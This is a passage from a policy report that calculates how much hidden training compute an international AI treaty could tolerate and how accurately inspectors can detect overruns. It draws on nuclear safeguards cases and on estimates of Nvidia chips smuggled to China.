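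A limit on the ratio has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite work by Epoch AI that gives a sensitivity of about 6.5, over ten times the estimate for time horizons. The estimates differ because they use different scales. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index measured in points, and Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of that index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and a model that scores 0.4 points higher has 1.5 times the capability. A treaty that limited the ratio to 1.5 would therefore tolerate a compute overrun of only 6 percent on this scale, but 125 percent for time horizons with g at 0.5 (author's calculations).

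Measuring the lead in months avoids this problem. If researchers stretched the capability scale so that g doubled, the measured doubling time would halve, and the product g × D would stay the same. To measure a lead, they only need to rank models by ability and find when the frontier reached the violator's level.

### Progress under the treaty is slower

The doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months apply when companies use more compute every year. Under a cap, compliant states can advance AI only through better algorithms, so when calculating a lead, D should be the slower doubling time under the treaty.

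If training compute stays flat, algorithms improve threefold a year and g is 0.5, horizons double about every 15 months. A secret doubling of compute then takes 7.6 months to match, compared with 3.5 or 1.8 months in the first table, and a six-month lead permits an overrun by a factor of only 1.7.

Progress could be slower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a low cap confined everyone to the slower rate, a six-month lead would permit an overrun of just 1.2, and matching a doubling would take 20 months. If algorithms instead improved 36-fold a year, the upper estimate from the 2026 trend, the same lead would permit a sixfold overrun. (These are the author's calculations.)

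A strict treaty therefore needs more accurate accounting than a lenient one if its purpose is to prevent a lasting lead.

### Tolerance when the other side can respond

Under the response standard, the tolerable error depends on how much warning the other side needs. Gan's model gives a way to estimate it. Two countries pause, and the follower, which starts six months behind, secretly resumes work. It advances through its own research and by absorbing methods that the leader has already developed, which he calls diffusion. If the leader stays paused, the follower catches up after:

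T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G/a)

G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up even though it started only six months behind.

Gan's follower runs its normal research programme in secret. Accurate accounting would leave it with fewer chips. In his model the speed of research grows as the square root of compute, so a follower with a quarter of its usual compute does its own research at half its usual speed. Solving the formula for compute gives a tolerable amount for each warning time:

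| Warning time the leader needs | Largest tolerable hidden programme, as a share of the follower's normal research compute |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 percent |
| 18 months | 16 percent |
| 24 months | 3 percent |
| 30 months | 0.6 percent |

(Author's calculations from Gan's constant-speed formula, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time.)

Each extra six months of warning reduces the tolerance about fivefold, because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion. Diffusion needs no compute in this model, so the accounting can slow only the follower's own research. The tolerances would be larger if a secret programme needed many chips to use the leader's methods.

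The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. In Gan's fuller model, compute doubles every six months during the pause, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. So the same percentage of hidden compute becomes more dangerous each year, even though the capability gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan notes that catching up may not be decisive. In his example, a follower that resumes on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it for something before then.

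Negotiators can also give inspectors more time to intervene by limiting processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals that ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and also limit processing speed, one to 10^19 FLOP per second and the other to 10^20. A state that had reached the cap would need another 347 days to exceed it by 30 percent at the lower speed, or 35 days at the higher speed (author's calculation). Either is far longer than the two hours that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would take to exceed MIRI's cap by the same percentage. But a speed limit helps only if inspectors can find the chips used to exceed it.

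### Lowering the cap instead of improving the measurement

If inspectors cannot measure compute accurately enough, negotiators can leave a safety margin. Suppose danger begins at X FLOP and the largest missed overrun is k. The worst violation that inspectors might miss uses k times the cap, so it stays at or below X if:

cap = X/k

If X is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors might miss a 10 percent overrun, the cap should be 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If they might miss a run twice the size of the cap, it should be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

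Everyone who complies pays for the margin. With g at 0.5, a model trained at the higher cap has a horizon 5 percent shorter than one trained at 10^26 FLOP, which sets its developer back about two weeks at the old pace of progress. At the lower cap, the horizon is 29 percent shorter and the delay is three and a half months. If inspectors improved their accuracy from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.1, the treaty could raise the cap by 82 percent without letting any undetected run reach the dangerous level. Every lawful developer could then train models with horizons about 35 percent longer. (These are the author's calculations.)

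*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes the same trade-off for domestic regulation. It calls thresholds below the frontier the most cautious choice but warns that they may create unnecessary burdens. A treaty could reduce the burden by leaving existing models in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that the margin would restrict only new models.

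The margin works only under the dangerous-level standard. A state that secretly uses double a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP stops at the dangerous level, but its model still has a horizon 41 percent longer than any model its rivals can lawfully train. Lowering the cap leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so governments that fear a rival's lead need better measurement or a faster response.

Setting a margin also requires a value for X, which nobody knows. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using training compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. As algorithms improve, a cap that starts with a twofold margin will lose that margin unless the parties keep lowering the cap.

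Treaty proposals differ far more over where to set the limit than inspectors are likely to differ over a run's compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed level. Those levels are 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. If the dangerous level were 10^26, two of the bans would start ten times too high to be safe, even with perfect measurement. The ban at 10^24 would leave a hundredfold margin, enough to absorb a tenfold accounting error. With g at 0.5, that margin would also limit compliant developers to a tenth of the horizon they could reach at 10^26 (author's calculation).

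### An ability that appears suddenly near the cap

The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly with compute. If a dangerous ability appears at a particular amount of compute, the tolerable overrun no longer depends on g. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the ability appears at 1.05 × 10^24. The tolerable overrun is then 5 percent, and a state that exceeds the cap by 10 percent gains an ability that complying states lack.

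Negotiators will not know where such a jump lies, but they can limit the chance that an undetected run reaches it. If it is equally likely to lie in any doubling between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example, the chance that an overrun of k reaches it is:

p = ln(k) / ln(100)

That is 2 percent for an overrun of 1.1, 6 percent for 1.3, 15 percent for 2 and 50 percent for 10. To keep the risk below 5 percent, inspectors would have to catch any overrun above 1.26. To keep it below 1 percent, they would have to catch anything above 1.05. (These are the author's calculations.)

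If the jump could lie anywhere between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, it has a one-in-three chance of lying below the cap, where lawful runs would reach it. Secretly doubling a run's compute would add only 10 percentage points to that risk. Negotiators would then reduce the danger more by lowering the cap than by improving inspections.

Smooth progress can look like a jump when a task allows no mistakes. Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a steady rate, so that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer doubles the training compute, the horizon grows by 41 percent and the model succeeds about once in 134 attempts. With ten times the compute, it succeeds about once in nine attempts (author's calculations, with g at 0.5).

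An inspector who ran each test a few times would see the ability appear somewhere between the twofold and the tenfold overrun. A state that could check results automatically might get the ability with a smaller overrun, by running the weaker model a thousand times and keeping the one attempt that worked. Extra training compute would then mainly reduce the number of attempts needed. How suddenly an ability appears therefore depends partly on how many chips the state has for running the model, as well as on how many it used for training.

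### Many moderate overruns

If a state trains ten separate models at 1.3 times the cap, each has a horizon about 14 percent longer than the treaty intended. Together they are not equivalent to one model trained at 13 times the cap.

The result changes if the state can continue training the same model from one run to the next. Ten successive runs at 1.3 times the cap would give a single model 13 times the permitted compute, and a horizon 3.6 times longer with g at 0.5. But ten runs at the cap would give it ten times the permitted compute and a horizon 3.2 times longer (author's calculation), so almost all of the gain comes from the treaty's failure to count earlier runs rather than from the accounting error. A treaty should therefore count all the compute in a model's history, including compute used to train any earlier model it was built from. This matters more than measuring each run to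 within a few percent.

Small overruns of a national limit accumulate even without such a loophole. If a state secretly uses k times the research compute of an otherwise equal rival, and e is again the exponent for research speed, its lead after t months is:

M = t × (k^e − 1)

Solving for k gives the overrun that keeps the lead within M months:

k = (1 + M/t)^(1/e)

| How long the violation continues | Tolerable overrun, e = 0.7 | Tolerable overrun, e = 0.5 |
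|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 3 years | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 1.15 | 1.2 |

(Author's calculations for a lead of at most six months.)

A treaty could tolerate an 80 percent overrun for one year but not if it continued, and over five years even a 20 percent overrun is at or beyond the limit. An annual audit would not restart the one-year period unless it uncovered the violation, because the state keeps what it has learned.

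### When the sensitivity itself is wrong

Errors in g matter more when the treaty permits a larger increase in horizon. If the permitted horizon is 1.1 times as long, the tolerable overrun is 1.27 for a g of 0.4 and 1.17 for a g of 0.6. If it is three times as long, the tolerable overrun is 16 for a g of 0.4 but only 6 for a g of 0.6 (author's calculations). A cautious negotiator should use the highest plausible value of g, because a higher g always gives a smaller tolerance.

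For a single run, a value near 0.5 may be cautious, since the results of Whitfill and colleagues and of Fithian suggest lower values for larger runs and longer tasks. For a national limit, 0.5 may be too low, because a state could use its extra chips to run AI researchers and gain more than the first table implies.

Under a lead standard, the uncertainty in g partly cancels. Because time horizons grow at g times the growth rate of effective compute, the product g × D is the number of months in which effective compute doubles, and the tolerable overrun becomes:

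k = (yearly growth factor of effective compute)^(M/12)

For a six-month lead, the tolerable overrun is the square root of the yearly growth factor in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold a year for pre-training to tenfold for all stages of development together. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows between 13.5-fold and 45-fold, so the tolerable overrun is between 3.7 and 6.7, whatever g is (author's calculation).

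The acceleration of 2026 widens the range. For a six-month lead, the tolerable overrun is 3.7x if effective compute is still growing 13.5-fold a year, and 12.7x if it is now growing about 160-fold (author's calculation). Both rates can match the same 3.6-month doubling time, so measuring horizons more precisely would not show which is right. That would require knowing how much compute recent models used, and Cunningham and colleagues say estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

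The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimates it at 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161. If g is 0.5, the tolerable overrun for a six-month lead ranges from 4.8 to 10.7 across that interval. A treaty that banned models above a fixed horizon, say 100 hours, would be subject to the possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found in the horizons. At the same g, a factor of 2.3 in horizon corresponds to a factor of 5.3 in compute (author's calculation), so inspectors who could measure compute only to within a factor of two would still enforce a more precise limit than inspectors who measured ability directly.

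## From a measurement's error to the largest violation it can miss

The tolerable overruns calculated so far range from a few percent to more than a factor of ten. To tell whether a verification system is good enough for a given tolerance, negotiators need to know the largest overrun it could miss, which is usually well above the instruments' stated error. If inspectors can measure compute "to within 10 percent", a state could exceed the cap by 20 or 30 percent and still have a fair chance of going undetected.

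### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose a state trains a model with exactly the permitted compute. Inspectors' estimates will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, so about half will be above the cap. If inspectors treated every estimate above the cap as a violation, they would accuse a compliant state about half the time. They therefore need to set an alarm threshold somewhat above the cap and take no action on estimates below it.

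Inspectors can then raise a false alarm, when a compliant state's reading is above the threshold, or miss a violation, when a cheating state's reading is below it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed violations, and inspectors can reduce both only by measuring better or more often.

The size of the errors matters too. The standard error (σ) is the typical distance between a reading and the truth. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings are within one standard error of the truth, and 95 percent are within about two.

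A reading has a 5 percent chance of being more than 1.645 standard errors too high. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors set the threshold 1.645σ above the cap. A violator's reading also has a 5 percent chance of being more than 1.645σ too low. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation, inspectors therefore need the true amount to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

smallest overrun reliably caught = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

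If the standard error is 10 percent of the cap, the threshold is about 16 percent above the cap, and inspectors reliably catch only overruns of about 33 percent or more. They would catch a 16 percent overrun half the time and a 10 percent overrun about a quarter of the time (author's calculations). By the same rule, reliably catching an actor that uses twice the cap requires a standard error of at most about 30 percent of the cap.

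Lyman (2005) explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the IAEA once used the rule in its inspections to work out how much missing nuclear material its accountants could expect to notice.

The factor of 3.29 comes from setting the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss at 5 percent each, and other choices are reasonable. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), a study of how to notice when one of six reactors stops running, uses 5 percent for false alarms and 10 percent for misses. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at around 1 percent.

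| False alarms | Missed violations | Overrun caught, in standard errors | With a 10 percent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 1.6 | 16 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 2.9 | 29 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 3.3 | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 4.0 | 40 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 4.7 | 47 percent |

(Author's calculations.)

### What "accurate to 10 percent" can mean

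Negotiators also need to ask what an accuracy figure refers to. It could be the standard error, the range that contains 95 percent of readings, or a limit that no reading's error exceeds. The largest overrun a measurement can miss is different in each case, and it never equals the quoted figure.

| Meaning of the accuracy figure | Largest missed overrun if the figure is 10 percent | If it is 30 percent |
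|---|---|---|
| The standard error | 33 percent | 99 percent |
| 95 percent of readings are this close | 17 percent | 50 percent |
| Every reading is this close | 20 percent | 60 percent |

(Author's calculations, with errors as a share of the cap. The first two rows allow 5 percent of each mistake.)

The last row has no false alarms and no misses, but the error counts twice. An honest state's reading could be 10 percent too high, so the threshold has to be 10 percent above the cap. A cheater's reading could be 10 percent too low, so a cheater can use 20 percent more than the cap without triggering an alarm. If a treaty borrowed Europe's 30 percent margin without defining it, the parties could disagree about whether they had agreed to catch a 50 percent overrun or only use of twice the cap.

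The calculations so far assume that the error is a fixed share of the cap. But the error often grows with the amount measured, because inspectors multiply several uncertain numbers together. The largest violation they can miss is then a total of e^(3.29s) times the cap, where s is the standard error as a proportion of the true amount.

| Overrun factor that inspectors must catch | Standard error needed if it is a fixed share of the cap | If it grows with the amount measured |
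|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| 1.3 | 9 percent | 8 percent |
| 2 | 30 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 | 270 percent | a factor of 2 |

(Author's calculations, with 5 percent of each mistake.)

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows how much the largest violation that can be missed depends on the alarm threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment put the odds of missing a 300-kiloton test at less than 1 in 40. That estimate assumes an alarm at the legal limit of 150 kilotons, which a lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons would set off half the time. To limit false alarms from such tests to 5 percent, analysts would have had to raise the threshold to about 270 kilotons. They would then have caught a 300-kiloton test only about 60 percent of the time, and reliably caught only tests above about 480 kilotons (author's calculations).

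The same correction applies to a safety margin. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the standard error is 10 percent, the cap should be about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough only if inspectors caught every overrun above 10 percent.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Inspectors can reduce random errors by averaging repeated measurements, because measurements that are too high tend to cancel out those that are too low. Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, which is the same in every measurement.

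Suppose inspectors estimate a cluster's work from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their assumed speed. Mistakes in recording the hours are probably random. But if inspectors assume the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed when they reach 50 percent, the cluster does 25 percent more work every day than they estimate.

For n measurements, the two kinds of error combine as follows:

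total standard error = √(random² / n + systematic²)

| Number of measurements | Total standard error | Largest missed overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 percent | 37 percent |
| 4 | 7.1 percent | 23 percent |
| 25 | 5.4 percent | 18 percent |
| Unlimited | 5 percent | 16 percent |

(Author's calculations, with a random error of 10 percent and a systematic error of 5 percent.)

After the first few measurements, inspectors gain more by reducing the systematic error than by repeating the measurement. They would usually do this by calibration. A program with a known number of operations could correct their estimates at a data centre, just as explosions of known size could correct the readings from a nuclear test site. The IAEA's safeguards glossary warns that an unknown bias remains even after correction.

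### When the violator chooses the conditions

Statistics of this kind assume that nobody is manipulating the errors. A state that wants to cheat will look for conditions in which inspectors' estimates are too low, then create those conditions.

For example, chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared work requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an operator could use this gap for illicit computation. Suppose inspectors allow 20 percent of a cluster's operations for repetition and other overheads. If the true overhead at honest sites varies by only a few percent, the statistical error looks small, but a cheater could cut the real overhead to almost nothing and use nearly all of the allowance. On 10,000 H100e at 40 percent utilisation, that would be enough for a 10^24 FLOP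 run in about two weeks (author's calculation).

The right measure against such an operator is a worst-case bound, the largest error the operator could cause without being noticed. Worst-case errors also add up faster than random ones. Three independent random errors of 10 percent combine to about 17 percent because they partly cancel, but an operator who controls all three can push them in the same direction and reach 30 percent.

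Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter with its alarm threshold set so that a data centre running only its declared work would cause false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. When the operator knew the threshold and used the most effective disguise they tested, it missed up to 73 percent of the observations.

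*Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts a system's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheater will pick the rule that is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of oversized runs at declared sites but find only 40 percent of hidden clusters, a rational violator would hide a cluster and face a 40 percent chance of discovery.

Worst-case bounds have a drawback, since a treaty's opponents can always imagine another way to cheat. Governments could get a more useful figure by paying skilled teams to try to cheat a test system and recording the largest undetected overrun.

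### Nuclear material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with these problems. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid, they compare what should be there with what they can measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = starting inventory + material received − material removed − ending inventory

As an illustration, suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and has 235 at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kilograms. That is almost two significant quantities, a significant quantity being the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. Accountants expect MUF to differ from zero because all four amounts are uncertain. It is sometimes negative, which means the plant measured more plutonium at the end of the year than the other three amounts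 imply.

When a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be exactly zero, and any other figure is a sign of a problem. Keeping a register of individual chips is like accounting for such items, while estimating the FLOP the chips performed is like accounting for powders and liquids.

The uncertainty of the MUF grows with the amount of material passing through the plant. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2 percent of that amount at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) applies the second figure to Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The standard error there would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. By the 3.29σ rule, the smallest loss that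 accountants could reliably detect would be about 260 kilograms. Using slightly different inputs, Marvin Miller of MIT estimated in 1990 that it was 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

To detect the loss of one significant quantity at Rokkasho, accountants would need a standard error of 0.03 percent. With a 1 percent error, they could detect it only at a plant handling less than about 240 kilograms of plutonium a year (author's calculations). Likewise, as a stock of chips grows, the same percentage error can hide more missing chips.

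More frequent accounting would help detect sudden thefts. In an average week Rokkasho would process about 154 kilograms, so with a 1 percent error accountants could detect a loss of about 5 kilograms. Miller recommended weekly accounts for this reason, but a full physical inventory takes about a week. Frequent accounts also help less against slow theft, and 150 grams a week would add up to a bomb's worth in a year. If the weekly errors were random, accountants could combine the weekly results and detect a yearly loss of about 37 kilograms. If the errors were systematic, the smallest yearly loss they could detect would still be about 260 kilograms (author's calculations).

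An operator can also remove material and hide the loss in the ordinary measurement discrepancy, a method the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. The operator can adjust the discrepancy with entries that nobody checks, such as material discarded as waste. A state could do the same under a compute treaty by falsely declaring chips broken or idle.

### What inspectors do about a large discrepancy

The IAEA classifies a significant amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) as a "possible anomaly", not as proof of theft, and investigates it. The investigation can take years.

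At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The operator said the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed cabinets where workers handled it. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but the operator's instrument for measuring the stuck material had an uncertainty of about 15 percent. The agency therefore could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that at least one bomb's worth was missing. It asked the operator to cut the cabinets open, and the operator refused. The dispute continued until an American campaign group made it public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

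A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked about 190 kilograms of plutonium in solution, or about 24 significant quantities, inside the plant. The loss was real but not a theft, and the accountants took eight months to notice it, even though the plant's operator had described its accounting as the most advanced in the world.

Lyman and Kuperman et al. are critics of the plutonium industry, and they chose cases where accounting failed. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals, partly because it knows that accounting alone is too weak. But the cases show that even cooperative countries can leave large discrepancies unexplained for years.

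The agency also lowered its standard when it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at large plants, adopting a goal based on what its measurements could detect. Lyman writes that it later dropped this goal too, and he thinks that dropping it may have hidden how weak the accounting was. Negotiators of a compute treaty will also be tempted to call an error tolerable because inspectors cannot measure more accurately.

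### Deterrence with imperfect detection

A severe penalty can make up for weak monitoring, as in the Office of Technology Assessment's example of the frozen river. To calculate how far, let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if inspectors accuse it, and p the chance that they do. A state that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G.

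An honest state also risks a false accusation, with probability α. Including that risk, the detection probability needed to deter cheating is:

p > (G + α × L) / (G + L)

| Loss if accused | Detection probability needed | Smallest overrun deterred, with a 10 percent standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | 15 percent | 6 percent |
| Equal to the gain | 53 percent | 17 percent |
| A tenth of the gain | 91 percent | 30 percent |

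(Author's calculations, with 5 percent false alarms and the same gain for every size of overrun.)

If the penalty is heavy, inspectors could deter a 6 percent overrun even with instruments that reliably catch only overruns of 33 percent or more. False alarms weaken this deterrence, since a state that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply.

Repeated checks add to deterrence. If each check has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, four independent checks together have a 94 percent chance. At 20 percent per check, which the IAEA calls a low verification level, ten checks have an 89 percent chance. Repeated checks work well for a hidden stock of chips, which a state must conceal for years, but less well for a single training run, which can finish in days, before the second check.

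The checks must also fail independently. Kimpson and colleagues found that a full day of observation caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so if each had given an independent chance of detecting a run, almost none would have escaped. Some runs probably stayed hard to detect throughout the day.

The argument for weak but repeated checks fails when the gain from cheating is large enough. A state that expects a permanent lead in AI may believe that nobody will be able to punish it later, which makes L close to zero. Mauricio Baker adds that weak monitoring gives honest states a reason to cheat too, because each fears that the other will cheat first.

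### Too many alarms

A low threshold catches smaller violations but produces more false alarms, and a treaty could involve very many checks. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 clusters every month and accept 5 percent false alarms. Honest operators would trigger about 600 alarms a year. If one check in 1,000 involved a real violation and inspectors caught 95 percent of those, only about 2 percent of all alarms would be genuine (author's calculations). Automated meters make this worse, since a meter that reports every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at a single site, even at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rate of 0.1 percent for a whole run.

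People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. Kuperman and colleagues report that operators of nuclear plants may ignore frequent alarms or switch the detectors off, so a more sensitive system can end up catching less. A false alarm could also lead a government to accuse a rival of breaking the treaty, or to leave the treaty because it believes the rival has already broken it.

Lyman argued in 2005 that inspectors should accept more false alarms. He wrote that after the attacks of September 11, most people tolerated occasional false alarms at airports for the sake of security. But airport staff can resolve a false alarm by searching a bag, whereas resolving one at Tokai took years and $100 million.

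Some false alarms also recur no matter how strict the threshold is. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other equipment with a similar rhythm would set it off. Inspectors would have to identify this equipment at each site in advance. Otherwise, a state could run such equipment until inspectors learned to ignore the alarm, and then start training.

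Adding a second, more accurate check lets inspectors catch smaller overruns without making more false accusations. Suppose the first check has a standard error of 10 percent and a threshold low enough that one in five readings of an honest state leads to a second check. The second check has a standard error of 3 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, an honest state faces an accusation in 0.2 percent of cases, and inspectors reliably catch overruns of 25 percent or more. With the first check alone and the same rate of false accusations, they would reliably catch only overruns above 45 percent (author's calculations).

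Honest states would undergo the second check often, so it would have to be routine and confidential and imply no guilt. The treaty would also have to guarantee access for the check by a deadline, so that an operator could not refuse as the one at Tokai did. The IAEA already lists being refused access it is entitled to as a possible anomaly.

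## How accurately chips and their use can be counted today

To know which overruns a real verification system would miss, negotiators need error figures for counts of a country's chips and of the work its declared chips did. No government has yet made either count under a treaty. The best evidence about chip counts comes from estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken to China, and the best evidence about work done comes from laboratory measurements of how much electricity a chip uses.

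### Estimating the chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chips smuggled into China despite these controls are the closest existing example of a hidden stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

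Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first, it collected 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose data centres seemed to hold far fewer chips than it had bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

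Epoch AI then discounted the total, because some allegations may be false or overstated. To account for unnoticed smuggling, it divided the result by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that comes to light. It assumes a median rate of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). A rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI chose its value partly by analogy with tax evasion, for which it uses 25 percent, and corporate fraud, for which it uses 33 percent.

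At the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed that a typical dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for chips that companies import without a dealer.

The estimate from the supply end was 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the estimate from the buyers' end was 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). The top of each range is nine or ten times the bottom. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from both, which narrows the range to a factor of five and a half. If prosecutors and reporters both tend to miss the same kind of scheme, averaging does not remove that shared error, and the combined range is too narrow.

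Other estimates broadly agree, but they share much of their method. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on that study. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI totals differ by 23 percent in number of chips but by 47 percent in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest models. An inventory that listed chips without their model numbers would leave the same uncertainty about total compute.

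Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on counting dealers. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the two largest alleged cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 190,000 H100e (author's calculation). Some of those servers may hold no AI chips, and others may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases. Still, a gap that large on one route makes the bottom of Epoch AI's interval look less likely than the middle.

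Open records that name specific chips show almost none of this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in three years of trade data. Together they amount to fewer than 1,000 H100e at the same prices (author's calculation). C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

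The highest recent figure comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter article from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is at least 1.1 million H100e, and more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient (author's calculation). The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include a further year of smuggling.

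### An audit of one company's chips

These are all estimates from a distance, whereas a treaty would send inspectors to the buildings. Nvidia recently tried to find a large number of chips that way. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000 of them, or 63 percent.

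Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found in them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Although Nvidia knew what it had shipped and had its customer's cooperation, outsiders still cannot tell whether the final error was close to zero or more than a third.

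The dispute also shows how uncertain the smuggling totals are. Megaspeed's missing chips make up about 40 percent of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of cases, although Epoch's model allows that none of them reached China. Grunewald also cites a press report, based on two unnamed sources, that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many of those chips Epoch's list already includes.

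### What a fivefold interval means for an opening inventory

Beijing could declare all of its smuggled chips in a treaty's first inventory rather than hide them from inspectors, and an amnesty might encourage it to. The smuggling estimates matter because the other side would use them to judge whether the declaration is complete.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.9 million, with a range from 1.5 million to 2.8 million. The fivefold uncertainty about smuggling therefore becomes a nearly twofold uncertainty about the whole stock. If China declared 1.5 million H100e, American analysts could not show from these estimates that the declaration was false, although it might leave out as many as 1.3 million. (These are the author's calculations. They treat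 the legal total as exact, which makes the range too narrow.)

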